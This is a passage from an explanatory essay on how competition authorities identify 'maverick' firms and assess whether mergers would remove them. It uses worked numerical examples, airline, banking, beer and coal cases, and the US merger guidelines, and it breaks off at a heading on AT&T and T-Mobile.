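Finally, the official would look for an event that changed Northwest's incentives alone, such as a sharp rise in its labour costs, and check whether other airlines' fare increases then began to hold. An event of this kind happened at US Airways, whose merger with American ended its discount programme, Advantage Fares. Kim and Park (2021), in *Examining the Coordinated Effects of the AA/USAir Merger*, found that airlines outside the merger then substantially raised their connecting fares on routes where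 US Airways had been dominant. They ruled out several other explanations but claim only that coordination may be the cause.

Airline data also show that such findings can depend heavily on the comparison group. Remer and Orchinik (2024) estimated how prices changed on the routes that Southwest and AirTran had both served before they merged. When they compared these price changes with those on other routes generally, the merger appeared to raise prices by 8 to 9 per cent. When they compared each route with the most similar unaffected ones, it appeared to lower prices by 9 to 19 per cent in the first year. The overlapping routes were few and differed in structure from the rest. An official should therefore try more than one reasonable comparison group before trusting a natural experiment.

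### Letting the data choose

Most statistical studies pick a likely maverick and then test whether it behaves like one. In *Maverick Firms*, Breunig and Menezes (2007) tried to find one without choosing a candidate first. They collected the interest rates that Australian mortgage lenders charged from January 2003 to October 2006, during which the Reserve Bank of Australia raised its own rate five times. Each rise increased every lender's costs, so differences in how lenders responded might show which were reluctant to charge more.

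The published version, *Empirical Approaches for Identifying Maverick Firms* (2008), uses two measures: how far a lender undercuts its rivals, and how it times its response to a change in costs. Bromfield explains how they work. The undercutting measure is the average gap between a lender's standard variable rate and the mean rate of all lenders in the same week. The timing measure is a score. In a period when the central bank only raises rates, it is roughly

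One possible maverick score for a firm is the sum of three terms. The first is the number of rises the firm passed on, multiplied by the average number of weeks it took to do so. The second is the number of rises it ignored, multiplied by a standard long delay. The third is the number of unprompted cuts minus the number of unprompted rises, also multiplied by a standard long delay.

Suppose the standard delay is eight weeks. A lender that passes on all five rises after two weeks each scores 5 × 2 = 10. One that passes on three after two weeks each and ignores the other two scores (3 × 2) + (2 × 8) = 22. If the second lender later makes up both missed rises in one unprompted increase, it loses 8 points and scores 14. Its borrowers then pay the same rate as the first lender's, but it still looks more like a maverick because the score counts rate changes without measuring their size.

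Something similar happened in the actual results, where a lender coded ASHL came top on both measures. Breunig and Menezes looked more closely and found that it had ignored two central bank rate rises in 2003, then made a large one-off increase, and afterwards followed the central bank as much as the large banks did. They found similar problems with their other candidates and, as Bromfield reports, regarded the attempt as relatively unsuccessful.

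Bromfield repeated the exercise with instant-access savings accounts in the United Kingdom from 2000 to 2009, where a maverick would pay savers more. The Post Office paid the highest rates, on average almost two percentage points above the mean, but ranked only 23rd on timing. Nationwide ranked first on timing and 35th on rates. Tesco, a supermarket with a small banking business, seemed a natural candidate because it ranked third on both. Bromfield doubted that it had much influence on its rivals, though, because it made only one unprompted increase in ten years and offered a single account. When he included every type of savings account, Tesco fell from third to 43rd on rates.

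The result also depended on the years chosen. Tesco paid the best rates on large deposits in every year from 2000 to 2005, and the Post Office did so from 2006 to 2008, a change that an average over the decade hides. Bromfield then tried two more elaborate methods, which track how each bank's rate adjusts towards its usual relation with the central bank's rate. His methods gave contrasting results, but the last, which treats rate rises and cuts separately, let him name the most likely candidates.

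The main limitation of the two original measures, which better data would not remove, is that neither includes rivals' responses. They rank lenders by how generous they are to customers, but a maverick is a firm whose conduct changes what others charge. The central bank's rate rises could not show which lender does this either, because they changed every lender's incentives at once. An authority could reasonably use such rankings to list candidates, but it would still need evidence like the Northwest episodes to choose among them.

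### What company documents can show

Internal documents are most useful for explaining why a firm made a decision, since price records show only the decision itself. E's owner might say in an email that she ignored Monday's increase because half her pumps were idle, and the official could check that reason against sales records. A rival's documents may be even more valuable. If A's owner wrote that he had dropped his increase because E would not follow, he was describing how E limited his own prices, at a time when he had no merger to defend.

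Company documents are poor evidence of what would happen without the firm, because the people who wrote them seldom had reason to consider it. They may also describe what a firm hopes to do rather than what it can do. In its complaint against AT&T's purchase of T-Mobile, the government cited T-Mobile's aim of raising its national share to 17 per cent. That target is evidence that T-Mobile had an incentive to win customers, but not that it had the network capacity to serve them or that it affected AT&T's prices.

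The word "maverick" in a document is weak evidence that a firm is one. In the case over H&R Block's purchase of the tax-software company TaxACT, the government offered a press release in which TaxACT called itself a maverick, and the court dismissed this as "a game of semantic gotcha". Bromfield points out that a merging firm may want to look ordinary so that the authority will approve the deal, while an outsider who wants to stop the deal may describe the same firm as a maverick. Documents written before anyone proposed the merger therefore deserve more weight.

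### Firms that only look like mavericks

The most common mistake is to treat any discounter as a maverick. In 2019 Eric Fruits argued on the antitrust blog Truth on the Market that the government had made this mistake with T-Mobile, which charged less than its rivals in 2011 but lagged behind them in introducing 4G. He said it was selling an inferior product at a lower price, as firms do in most markets. The objection is fair but not conclusive, because a cheaper, worse product can still limit rivals' prices if enough customers would switch to it if the price gap widened. Calling a discounter a maverick is a mistake if rivals raise their prices, the discounter keeps its own the same, and few customers switch to it, because the rivals then have no reason to reverse the increase.

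An official can also rely on past conduct after its cause has disappeared. Southwest's reputation rests on its low costs. According to Kwoka and colleagues, it spent 7.4 cents per seat-mile in 2002, compared with an average of 10.3 cents at the older airlines. By 2012 it spent 14.8 cents, slightly more than their 14.2. Between 2007 and 2012 it cut nearly a tenth of its domestic departures. In 2011 it told investors that it would keep capacity flat "or slightly down", and its large rivals made similar statements.

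Southwest's effect on fares also varied with its share of a route's passengers. Where it had less than a quarter, the established airlines' prices were 21 per cent lower. They were a further 8.9 per cent lower where it had between a quarter and a half, a further 7.4 per cent lower where it had between a half and three-quarters, and no further lower where it had more. Kwoka and colleagues take this as a sign that Southwest competes less aggressively where it dominates. The evidence is suggestive, but even on those routes its presence went with much lower fares. Its cost advantage had also partly returned by 2019. This is a reason to check the current state of whatever once explained a firm's behaviour, since a firm can still be known as a maverick after its cost advantage has gone, or as a former maverick after it has returned.

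Sometimes the evidence points to several mavericks at once. An opponent of the T-Mobile and Sprint merger claimed that both companies were mavericks, and Fruits objects to that claim. Two firms can be equally reluctant to coordinate, as with the two 31.5 per cent sellers in the busy-period example. But if either would hold the price down without the other, a third firm could buy one of them and the price would not change. A long list of mavericks may also mean that the market is competitive. The official can separate the candidates by looking for occasions when one went along and the other did not, as the 1998 record allows for Northwest and United.

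A firm may have good reason to refuse to go along with its rivals but too little capacity for its refusal to matter. Bromfield and Olczak describe a European case about industrial gases, Linde/BOC, in which the Commission accepted that another rival competed aggressively but doubted its ability to expand. Fruits considers the ability and incentive to expand quickly a necessary condition for being a maverick, and the earlier examples support him. In the price-cap example, the low-cost firm sells 10 units at 6 and has capacity for 15. Its rivals would earn about 51 between them if they ignored its price and set their own, compared with 60 from matching it, so they match it. If the firm had capacity for only 10 units, its rivals would earn 62.5 by ignoring its price and charging 6.50, and the cap would fail. An official can detect this problem when rivals keep their prices up despite the firm's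 price cuts.

### Is the concept too loose to use?

Fruits concludes that authorities should abandon the maverick concept. He complains that they can always find a reason to oppose a merger, because they can say that a large firm would gain a monopoly, that mid-sized firms would coordinate, or that a small firm is a maverick. After thirty years, he writes, the maverick remains "a concept in search of a model". Existing models either assume that the firm is aggressive or explain its behaviour by its costs, in which case "maverick" seems to him just another name for a low-cost firm.

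Kwoka and colleagues answered part of this a year later with their model of a small, low-cost firm that starts to cooperate once it grows or its cost advantage shrinks. The profit-sharing rule is questionable, but the model's predictions are testable. The complaint about costs is weaker than it looks, because if a cost gap explains the refusal to coordinate, an official can measure the gap and assess whether it will last. "Maverick" is then shorthand for those findings and doesn't assume that the firm is also bold.

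The tests can also go against the authority, so the concept can't be used to condemn every merger. Tesco's bank looked like a maverick on two rankings, but it failed when Bromfield tested whether it constrained other firms. The evidence for Northwest is stronger because its rivals repeatedly reversed their own price increases when Northwest refused to match them, although its motive for refusing remains unclear.

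Stable market shares do not show whether a firm is constraining its rivals. In the price-cap example, the rivals match the low price and nobody's share changes, even though one firm is holding the price a full euro below what the others want. Fruits's main factual argument about T-Mobile relies on shares. T-Mobile's rose from 11 to 17 per cent by the end of 2016, with about half the increase coming from a merger with another small company, while AT&T's stayed at 32 per cent and Verizon's rose from 33 to 35. Fruits infers that T-Mobile may never have threatened either of them, but the same shares could also occur if T-Mobile had constrained both. Choosing between these explanations requires evidence of whether AT&T and Verizon changed their prices in response to T-Mobile's.

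His criticism is stronger in markets where such evidence is scarce. Airlines post their fares publicly, so each refusal to coordinate leaves a dated record. A supplier that negotiates privately with each customer may refuse for years without any public trace, and a suitable natural experiment may never occur. The official then has only the list of features, which many ordinary firms share. Baker keeps the structural presumption for such cases.

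## Assessing how the merger changes the maverick's incentives

Once an official knows why a firm refuses to coordinate, she has to work out whether that reason would still hold after the merger. She can do this by asking which term of the incentive constraint the merger changes: G (the profit from coordinating), D (the profit from undercutting once) or P (the profit during the punishment). A merger can also change how quickly the other firms respond to undercutting.

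The next four examples use the earlier market, in which buyers take 100 units at a coordinated price of 10, sellers have a cost of 4 and δ is 0.8. A seller with ordinary costs then needs 20 per cent of the market before it will coordinate.

### A rival buys the maverick

This kind of merger changes incentives mainly by raising G, the amount earned per period under coordination. When the 45 per cent seller bought the 10 per cent seller, G for the owner of the small firm's plant rose from 60 to 330, while D stayed at 600.

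But the merged firm can keep the maverick's incentives. Suppose the shares are 65, 25 and 10 per cent, and the smallest seller has a cost of 2, so it needs 40 per cent of the market to coordinate. If the largest seller buys it and moves all its production to the cheaper method, the merged firm has 75 per cent and coordinates. If the middle seller does the same, the merged firm has 35 per cent and still refuses to coordinate. The outcome therefore depends on the buyer's size and on whether the buyer can use the maverick's technology.

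Where firms sell different brands, the merger also raises P, because ordinary competition is less intense with one fewer firm and returning to it is a milder punishment. This makes deviation more attractive, so the official has to check that the increase in G outweighs this effect.

### The maverick buys a rival

Companies sometimes argue that a merger would turn a small maverick into a stronger one. Whether it would depends on what the maverick buys. In this market, a seller with limited capacity refuses to coordinate only if it can supply more than five times what it currently sells. Suppose a maverick sells 10 units and can supply 60, and it buys a rival that sells 15 units and has no spare capacity. The purchase raises its sales by 150%, to 25 units, but its capacity by only 25%, to 75 units. It can now supply only three times what it sells, so it starts to coordinate.

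If the maverick instead buys a nearly idle plant that sells 2 units and could supply 60, it can supply ten times what it sells. D doubles while G rises by a fifth, so the firm is even less willing to coordinate than before. When a merger is said to give a maverick "scale", officials should therefore ask whether it is acquiring customers or spare capacity.

### Other firms merge

A merger between two other firms can change how soon they notice the maverick's price cuts. Suppose the shares are 38, 37 and 25 per cent, and rivals take two periods to respond to a price cut. Each seller then needs a share of at least 36 per cent to go along with coordination, so only the smallest, the maverick, refuses. If the two larger firms merge, one owner sees every customer the maverick takes from either of them. If this shortens the delay to one period, the maverick needs only 20 per cent and goes along.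 Its own business hasn't changed, but it can now earn D for only half as long.

The merging firms might also control something the maverick needs. Levenstein and Suslow note in *The 2023 Merger Guidelines and Coordinated Effects* that, under the current US guidelines, the agencies may consider whether a merged firm could make coordination easier by threatening to limit dependent rivals' access to a related product. Their earlier research found that cartels often use such relationships with suppliers or distributors to hold themselves together.

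The threat lowers P in the constraint, which is the seller's profit per period during a price war. A seller with a cost of 2 can normally earn 200 per period in a price war, so it needs 40 per cent of the market. Suppose a rival buys the only supplier of an essential ingredient and would cut the seller off for undercutting the others. P then falls to zero, and the seller needs only 20 per cent. The rival may never have to carry out the threat, in which case nobody would see a refusal to supply. The official should still check that the threat is credible, because refusing to supply a good customer costs the supplier money.

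### The merger creates a new maverick

Lower costs raise D and P as well as G, so a merger that makes two firms more efficient can make the merged firm unwilling to coordinate. Suppose three sellers have shares of 60, 20 and 20 per cent and each has a cost of 4. Each meets its constraint, and the price is 10. The two smaller sellers then merge. If the merger lowers their cost to 1, the merged firm needs a share of about 47 per cent to keep coordinating but has only 40, so it stops coordinating and the price falls to about 4. Buyers are much better off, even though the merger raises the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index by 800 points.

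If the merger lowers their cost only to 3, the merged firm needs about 31 per cent, so it continues to coordinate. The price stays at 10 and the firm keeps the whole saving. In this example the cost has to fall by more than half before buyers gain anything, so a merging firm that claims it will become a maverick has to prove a very large saving.

Cost savings can also make coordination easier if they make the firms' costs more alike, as Daubenspeck, Maxwell Koegel and colleagues explain in *Recent Advances in Economic Methodology for Coordinated Effects* (2023). The paper describes how the economists Mitsuru Igami and Takuo Sugaya simulated a merger within the vitamin C cartel of the 1990s that would have eliminated BASF, the member with the highest costs. E. Merck, which had the highest costs of the remaining members, would then have gained 47 per cent more from coordinating than before.

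### Suppliers who could divide up contracts

These examples all involve a posted price. Many suppliers instead bid for one contract at a time and coordinate by leaving particular contracts to one another. In *Coordinated Effects in Merger Review* (2021), Loertscher and Marx use their market-division test to measure the risk that a group of firms would limit competition among themselves. The result depends on how strong the firms outside the group are, how strong and how similar those inside it are, how much power buyers have, and whether any of the firms also owns a supplier or customer.

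In this made-up example, a buyer will pay up to 100 for each contract. A plant's cost of filling a contract is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and only its owner knows it. The cheapest firm wins and receives a price equal to the next cheapest firm's cost, or 100 if nobody else bids. Firms A and B have one plant each, and firm M has two.

When A, B and M all compete, A and B each earn 5 per contract on average. If A and B take turns to bid, whichever bids faces only M and expects to earn 8.3. Each would need 60 per cent of the turns to do as well as before, so they cannot both gain. Without M, each would earn 16.7 by competing and 50 by bidding alone, so each would need only a third of the turns.

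M is a maverick in Loertscher and Marx's sense because A and B can profitably coordinate only without it. If A buys M, A needs 40 per cent of the contracts to make coordination worthwhile and B needs 10 per cent, which leaves half the contracts for them to share. The average price rises from 43 to 55 if the two firms compete after the merger, and to 100 if they divide the contracts.

Here the test only compares coordinating with competing. It covers G and P but leaves out D, so firms that pass it might still cheat. It also takes the group's membership as given. If M joined the scheme too, all three firms could gain, so an official who calls M a maverick must still explain what keeps M out.

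Loertscher and Marx also report trade-offs between unilateral and coordinated effects that earlier work had missed. Such a trade-off can arise, for example, if A and B have two plants each and M has only one. A and B can then profitably take turns even though M keeps bidding. The average price is 37 if all three compete, 53 if A and B merge, and 58 if they stay separate and take turns. The merger does less harm than the turn-taking because the merged firm can use the cheapest of its four plants for every contract. An authority that blocked the merger because of its unilateral effect might leave buyers worse off if A and B then coordinated.

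Loertscher and Marx (2019), in *Merger review for markets with buyer power*, find that buyer power makes a merger less profitable and so makes perfect collusion more attractive by comparison.

### Price leadership in American beer

American beer is one of the few markets for which economists have estimated the incentive constraint from actual prices. *Oligopolistic Price Leadership and Mergers* (Miller, Sheu and Weinberg, 2021) studies two deals. In June 2008 the second- and third-largest brewers, Miller and Coors, combined their US businesses in a joint venture called MillerCoors. The Justice Department allowed this because it expected savings in distribution to offset the lost competition. Later the market leader, Anheuser-Busch InBev (ABI), tried to buy all of Grupo Modelo, the Mexican brewer of Corona.

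In the model, ABI begins each year by proposing an amount, the "supermarkup", to add to the prices that would prevail if every brewer competed. Miller and Coors adopt it only if doing so is more profitable than undercutting ABI and then facing a return to ordinary competition. ABI therefore proposes the supermarkup that earns ABI the most among those both will accept. Modelo and Heineken stay outside the arrangement and set prices to maximize their current profit.

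Miller and colleagues used supermarket scanner data for 13 brands in 37 regions, from two years before the joint venture and two years after it. Supermarkups can't be observed directly, so for any assumed supermarkup, they used observed prices and an estimate of demand to calculate what each beer would have cost to make and deliver. They then looked for the version of the model in which ABI's costs moved in line with the importers' after 2008, since the joint venture was no reason for them to diverge. A model of ordinary competition could explain ABI's price increases only if ABI's costs had risen by about 66 cents per 12-pack relative to the importers', and the researchers found no sign of such a rise.

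The estimated supermarkup averaged $1.20 per 12-pack before the joint venture and $1.80 after it. In 2007 Coors was the maverick in Baker's sense, because it kept ABI from setting a higher supermarkup. Following ABI earned Coors 25 per cent more than ordinary competition would have, but undercutting ABI for a year would have earned it 35 per cent more.

The joint venture loosened that constraint. Without the venture, by their estimate, Coors would have been indifferent in 2010 between following and undercutting, each worth $16.01 million. Had the two businesses merged with prices and costs unchanged, following would have been worth $47.41 million to MillerCoors and undercutting $46.93 million. That gap gave ABI room to raise the supermarkup. The merger also raised D and P, as the constraint implies for firms with different brands, but it raised G by more.

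Miller and colleagues then simulated both deals. These are the price changes in 2010 dollars per 12-pack, at a time when a 12-pack of Bud Light cost about $10 and one of Corona about $13:

| | MillerCoors, with its cost savings | MillerCoors, no savings | ABI–Modelo, no savings | ABI–Modelo, large savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supermarkup on domestic beer | +0.51 | +0.39 | +0.40 | +0.32 |
| ABI's prices | +0.50 | +0.55 | +0.59 | +0.32 |
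| Miller's prices | +0.67 | +0.90 | | |
| Coors's prices | +0.52 | +1.28 | | |
| MillerCoors's prices | | | +0.48 | +0.32 |
| Modelo's prices | −0.03 | −0.04 | +3.39 | +1.53 |

Prices still rise after the Modelo deal even with the "large savings", which are just big enough to cancel its unilateral effect. With MillerCoors, the savings increase the supermarkup from 39 cents to 51. The Justice Department was right that savings would largely cancel the unilateral effect, but the savings also made coordination easier.

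The Modelo deal changes the constraint on MillerCoors, a firm outside the merger. MillerCoors follows ABI's price increases only if it doesn't lose too many drinkers to Corona. Once ABI owns Corona and raises its price, MillerCoors loses fewer drinkers to it and will accept a higher supermarkup. Baker's approach would lead an official to identify MillerCoors as the maverick, yet ABI can relax the constraint on MillerCoors by buying Modelo.

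In its 2013 complaint against the deal, the Justice Department described much the same mechanism. As Miller and colleagues quote it, ABI announced price increases in late summer and MillerCoors largely followed, while Modelo resisted. Modelo had a "Momentum Plan" to gain share by "shrinking the price gaps" between its beers and cheaper ones. In its planning documents, ABI aimed to make its pricing simple and transparent so that competitors could understand it. The Department concluded that the purchase would remove the constraint Modelo placed on both larger brewers. It approved the deal only after Modelo's US brands had gone to another company.

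The simulation quantifies the harm alleged in the complaint but does not independently confirm it, because Miller and colleagues relied on the complaint to decide which brewers led, followed and stayed outside the arrangement. They also model Modelo as an ordinary competitor that maximises its current profit, with no special preference for low prices. In their model, the price of domestic beer rises because ABI buys the largest brewer outside the arrangement, and would rise even if Modelo had never had a Momentum Plan. This supports the Department's decision to oppose the deal more than it supports the idea that Modelo was unusually disruptive.

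The exact figures depend on a number used in place of δ, which Miller and colleagues put at 0.26. This number reflects how much brewers value future profits, how long a brewer could undercut the others before they responded, and how long the punishment would last, so 0.26 doesn't necessarily mean that brewers value a dollar next year at 26 cents today. Values near 0.20 and 0.30 fit the data almost as well, but the supermarkup's rise between 2007 and 2010 is about 40 cents at 0.20 and about 78 cents at 0.30.

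### Following a price rise without a threat

Brewers in this model follow ABI partly because they fear a return to competition. In their 2010 guidelines, the US agencies added parallel accommodating conduct, a kind of coordination that supposedly does not involve this fear. Each firm responds to its rivals' moves in the way that suits it best, without meaning to punish anyone, but these responses still encourage price increases.

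Harrington (2013), in *Evaluating Mergers for Coordinated Effects and the Role of "Parallel Accommodating Conduct"*, argues that this conduct does depend on punishment. Carl Shapiro, one of the main designers of the guidelines, had described a price leader whose rivals know that it will probably withdraw an increase if they don't follow. Harrington replies that the withdrawal is the punishment. A rival that doesn't match the increase gains customers now but loses the higher price later, the same trade-off as in the incentive constraint. On this view, American Airlines punished Northwest each time it withdrew a fare increase that Northwest had refused to match, even if American's managers only wanted their passengers back.

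An official who believed that punishment was irrelevant might skip the usual checks, and Harrington gives two cases in which that would be a mistake. If firms negotiate secret discounts from their list prices, a leader can't tell whether the others have followed its increase. If rivals can sign customers to long contracts before the leader withdraws its increase, they keep most of the gain from not raising their own prices. In both cases a merger is unlikely to lead to accommodating conduct.

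Harrington does think the guidelines added something useful about the coordination problem. Firms with little prior understanding between them may come to coordinate by raising prices and seeing who follows. A merger can make that easier by leaving fewer rivals. A leader with two rivals must believe that each will read its price increase as an invitation and will expect the other to read it the same way, while a leader with one rival only has to consider how that rival will respond. The Justice Department opposed the merger of the telephone companies WorldCom and Sprint partly because it was concerned about this kind of accommodation. After the merger, WorldCom would have needed only AT&T to follow its lead.

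Buying a maverick can create this understanding. In the three-seller market, the price was 4 and no seller made a profit. If one of the large sellers pays a lot for the small one, the other large seller may reasonably conclude that the buyer expects the price to rise, since the business is worth little otherwise. Harrington argues that the purchase then removes the firm that was keeping the price down and also shows the remaining firms what to expect of each other. An official can look for this by asking whether the purchase price makes sense without higher market prices. She should also allow for innocent explanations, such as cost savings.

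Harrington accepts that one kind of coordinated effect needs no punishment. It can arise when a market has more than one possible outcome in which each firm is doing the best it can, given what the others do. His example is firms that choose how much to produce and must pay a fixed cost to stay open. Suppose the price is 12 minus total output, each firm's fixed cost is 5 per period, and there are no other costs. Four firms each produce 2.4 units, and the price is 2.4. Two of them merge and close one of the businesses. The three remaining firms could each produce 3 units at a price of 3. But if the merged firm and one rival each produce 4 units, the last firm could earn at most 4 by staying, which doesn't cover its fixed cost. It leaves, and the price settles at 4.

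Neither of the remaining firms then has any reason to change its output, so they don't need to watch each other for cheating. If the firm that leaves was a maverick, the merger has removed it without either merging firm buying it. To assess this risk, an official would study fixed costs and the chance of exit, and would learn little from how quickly firms could detect a price cut.

### What an analyst can do without good data

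The beer model works only under demanding conditions. Daubenspeck and colleagues, one of whom built the beer model, recommend such simulations for markets where firms already coordinate and the analyst knows how. Merger investigations often provide much of the other information needed, such as prices, sales and costs. But the economists who studied vitamins relied on evidence prosecutors had gathered from an actual cartel, and few analysts will have anything comparable.

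The most serious gap concerns mavericks that have blocked coordination completely. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot predict when a merger would cause coordination to begin. They also assume that a merger does not change which firms coordinate, how fast they respond to cheating or which firms are in the market, although it could change all of these. A method like Loertscher and Marx's can start from a competitive market, but the analyst needs bidding records good enough to estimate each supplier's costs.

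Simpler screens are a poor substitute for assessing the maverick's incentives. *Coordinated Effects in the 2010 Horizontal Merger Guidelines* (Gayle, Marshall and colleagues, 2011) shows that measures of upward pricing pressure are inadequate where coordination is a concern. These measures estimate how much a merged firm gains from raising its own prices, so they would miss most of the harm when the largest petrol station buys the discounter on the edge of town. *The Structural Presumption* (Wohlleben, 2025) uses simulated mergers and finds that a stricter concentration threshold doesn't appear to improve the detection of coordinated effects. *Are we there yet* reports that analysts still mostly rely on a qualitative checklist of market features.

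Harrington describes the Coordinated Price Pressure Index, a tool that lies between a checklist and a full simulation. The index is the largest price increase that one firm would be willing to start and a rival would be willing to follow, and the analyst compares it before and after the merger. It assumes that the leader is certain its rival will follow, which is a strong assumption for firms that have never coordinated.

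An official with little data can still use the incentive constraint to find out whether she needs more. Suppose a small firm sells 10 units, and she knows only that δ is between 0.7 and 0.9. The firm refuses to coordinate if it can supply more than 10/(1 − δ) units, which is about 33 when δ is 0.7 and 100 when δ is 0.9. If its plant can produce 120 units, it refuses at every value of δ in that range, and she can be fairly confident that a large rival would remove a real obstacle to coordination by buying it. If the plant can produce only 60, the firm's choice depends on δ, so she has to find out how fast the other firms respond to price cuts before she can say what the merger would do.

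## Proving the case in the United States

US officials cannot block a merger themselves, even after working out what it would do to a maverick. The Department of Justice has to persuade a federal judge. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which also reviews mergers, usually asks a judge for a preliminary injunction to delay the deal while it tries the case in its own tribunal. The judge's ruling on the injunction tends to settle the matter, because few companies are willing to wait for the tribunal.

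### What the government must prove

Section 7 of the Clayton Act covers acquisitions whose effect "may be" to lessen competition substantially, in any line of commerce and any section of the country, so the government does not have to show that prices are certain to rise. Collins sums up the modern reading as a reasonable probability of harm to an identifiable set of customers, through higher prices, lower quality or slower innovation. If prices were already falling, a slower fall counts as an increase. In newer teaching notes, Collins (2026) doubts that judges do much with the phrase "reasonable probability" beyond repeating it. Because the statute covers "any section of the country", a judge can stop an airline merger that hurts travellers on some routes even if it helps travellers on others.

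Most courts allocate the burden of proof as the appeals court did in *Baker Hughes*. The government first defines the market and shows that the merger would raise concentration enough to trigger the structural presumption. The companies must then produce evidence that the concentration figures are a poor guide to the merger's effect on competition, for example because new firms could easily enter. The stronger the government's figures, the stronger this evidence must be. If the companies meet that burden, the government, which bears the burden of persuasion throughout, must convince the judge on all the evidence.

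The government usually raises a maverick claim last, as a reason to believe what the concentration figures suggest. In principle, it could start with one. The U.S. Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission's *Merger Guidelines* (2023) cite a 2019 appeals court ruling that the government can open its case with facts about the particular market instead of concentration statistics. But the agencies have seldom needed to. Collins lists fifteen successful federal challenges from 2000 to 2015, and in every one for which he gives the post-merger HHI, it was above 2,700. He adds that since the early 1980s the agencies have sued only where they alleged very high shares and concentration. No judge in those cases had to decide whether the loss of a maverick would be enough by itself.

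### Three versions of the guidelines

The agencies' guidelines explain how officials choose which mergers to oppose. The Congressional Research Service (2024) notes that the guidelines do not bind courts, though judges often cite them. Every version since 1992 has included the concept of a maverick firm, with a different definition each time.

| Guidelines | Who is a maverick | What the agencies infer from losing one | Concentration at which they presume harm |
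|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | A firm with a greater incentive to deviate than most of its rivals | Coordination may become more likely, more successful or more complete | HHI above 1,800, up by more than 100 |
| 2010 | A firm that plays a disruptive role, to customers' benefit | Coordinated harm is likely if the market is vulnerable to it | HHI above 2,500, up by more than 200 |
| 2023 | A firm with a disruptive presence in the market | They may conclude that the risk of coordination has materially increased | HHI above 1,800, or a merged share above 30 per cent; in both cases up by more than 100 |

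The 1992 definition is the closest to the incentive constraint. In 2010 the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission instead described what a maverick does, with several examples: a firm with a new technology or business model, one that leads price cuts or resists increases, one that can expand quickly with spare capacity, and one that has often refused to follow industry norms. They also discussed mavericks among the general kinds of evidence that a merger is harmful, outside the chapter on coordination. A firm could therefore count as a maverick because its new technology threatened one large incumbent, even if there was no coordination to disrupt. This made the term more useful to officials but less precise. The agencies also warned that the line between unilateral and coordinated effects may be blurred.

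The current guidance is in *Guideline 3*, which the U.S. Department of Justice and the FTC issued jointly. It lists three primary factors: a highly concentrated market, past coordination or attempts at it, and the elimination of a maverick. Any one of these can lead the agencies to conclude that a merger materially increases the risk of coordination, so on paper losing a maverick weighs as much as high concentration.

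The agencies count past attempts to coordinate as evidence even when they failed. They reason that firms would not have tried if coordination had looked hopeless, and that having fewer rivals after a merger may make the next attempt succeed. An official could therefore cite the fare increases that Northwest defeated in 1998 as evidence both that Northwest was a maverick and that the other airlines wanted to coordinate.

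The definition of a maverick in Guideline 3 contains little economics, but the agencies add a condition about incentives. A maverick reduces the risk of coordination only "so long as the maverick retains the disruptive incentives that drive its behavior". Losing those incentives therefore counts against a merger just as losing the firm does. A buyer with 30 per cent of the market to protect does not answer the objection by promising to keep the maverick's brand and staff. The condition also covers a maverick outside the merger if the deal would change its incentives, for example by helping its rivals notice its price cuts sooner. But merging companies can use the condition too, by arguing that the supposed maverick had stopped being disruptive before anyone proposed to buy it.

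Officials can also make their case without calling the firm a maverick. The secondary factors include the removal of a firm whose incentives differ from those of most others, and the agencies give the example of a small firm that has more to gain from new business than its rivals have. The small seller in the three-seller market fits that description, and officials would not have to claim that it has a disruptive history.

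### The presumption that the agencies dropped

In their July 2023 draft, the U.S. Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission wrote that they would "presume" a greater risk of coordination if any of the three primary factors was present. In the final text of December, they wrote that they "may conclude" the risk is greater. Cravath's *Merger Guidelines Issued by FTC and DOJ* (2023), a law firm's memo, points out that highly concentrated markets kept their presumption while mavericks and past attempts to coordinate lost theirs. In the overview of the final guidelines, however, the agencies still commit to "infer" harm, subject to rebuttal, if a market is highly concentrated or has seen anticompetitive coordination. They make no such commitment about mavericks. The three factors are therefore equal in the detailed text, but the maverick is the weakest in the summary.

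The change matters most for very small mavericks. A merger raises the HHI by twice the product of the two firms' shares. If a firm with 20 per cent of a highly concentrated market buys a maverick with 4 per cent, the index rises by 160 points, which is enough for a presumption of harm under the 1992 and 2023 thresholds but not under those of 2010. If the maverick has 2 per cent, the index rises by only 80 points, which is too little for a presumption based on concentration under any of the three. Under the draft, the agencies would have presumed harm anyway because the target was a maverick.

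The draft also cited the Supreme Court's 1964 decision against Alcoa's purchase of Rome Cable, an aggressive competitor with little more than 1 per cent of its market, but the final text omits the citation. Collins reports the conventional view that the market shares in that case are far too low to support a presumption today.

Dropping the presumption was probably right. Companies and officials both use "maverick" loosely, and a presumption would have helped whoever could attach the label to a firm. An official who can show why the firm refuses to coordinate can make the case without a presumption.

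The 2023 guidelines remain in effect, although many lawyers expected the second Trump administration to withdraw them. In *Merger Guidelines*, Ferguson (2025), the FTC's new chairman, told his staff on 18 February 2025 that the guidelines still applied. He said they largely restated earlier versions and case law, and argued that no business could plan around guidelines that were "one election away from rescission". WilmerHale's *Here to Stay?* (2025) reports that the Department of Justice confirmed the same position. Brown (2026), in *US FTC leaning on merger guidelines to assess AI deals*, reports that an FTC lawyer said in January 2026 that the agency was using them to assess deals involving artificial intelligence. Mondaq's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026), a review of the third quarter of that year, still treats them as current.

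### Arch Coal and Triton (2004)

Arch Coal wanted to buy Triton Coal, which owned two mines in the southern Powder River Basin of Wyoming, and then sell one of them to another company, Kiewit. The FTC described Triton as a maverick and argued that the deal would make it easier for the remaining producers to hold back output and so raise the price that power stations paid.

Judge John Bates refused the injunction. The concentration figures were just high enough to trigger the presumption, but he considered them weak, so the companies needed less evidence to rebut it. He also doubted that the producers could coordinate, because utilities bought coal through confidential bids and long contracts, and a producer could not easily see what its rivals had offered. He found no proof that the producers had coordinated before.

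The judge looked for signs that Triton was a maverick, either unusually aggressive pricing or an unusual effect on the market, and found neither. Triton's costs were high, and it had not led prices down. In theory, a high-cost firm can still be a maverick. In the three-seller market, a seller with higher costs than its rivals needs the same 20 per cent share to coordinate as an ordinary seller, because its gain from undercutting and its loss from a price war shrink by the same proportion. A small high-cost seller with plenty of spare capacity would still refuse to coordinate. But high costs give a firm no special reason to refuse, and without evidence of disruptive conduct, the FTC had little to show that Triton differed from the other producers.

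The FTC lost mainly for reasons other than its maverick claim. Proving that the firm was a maverick would have made little difference, because the other firms could not have coordinated even without it.

### AT&T and T-Mobile (2011)

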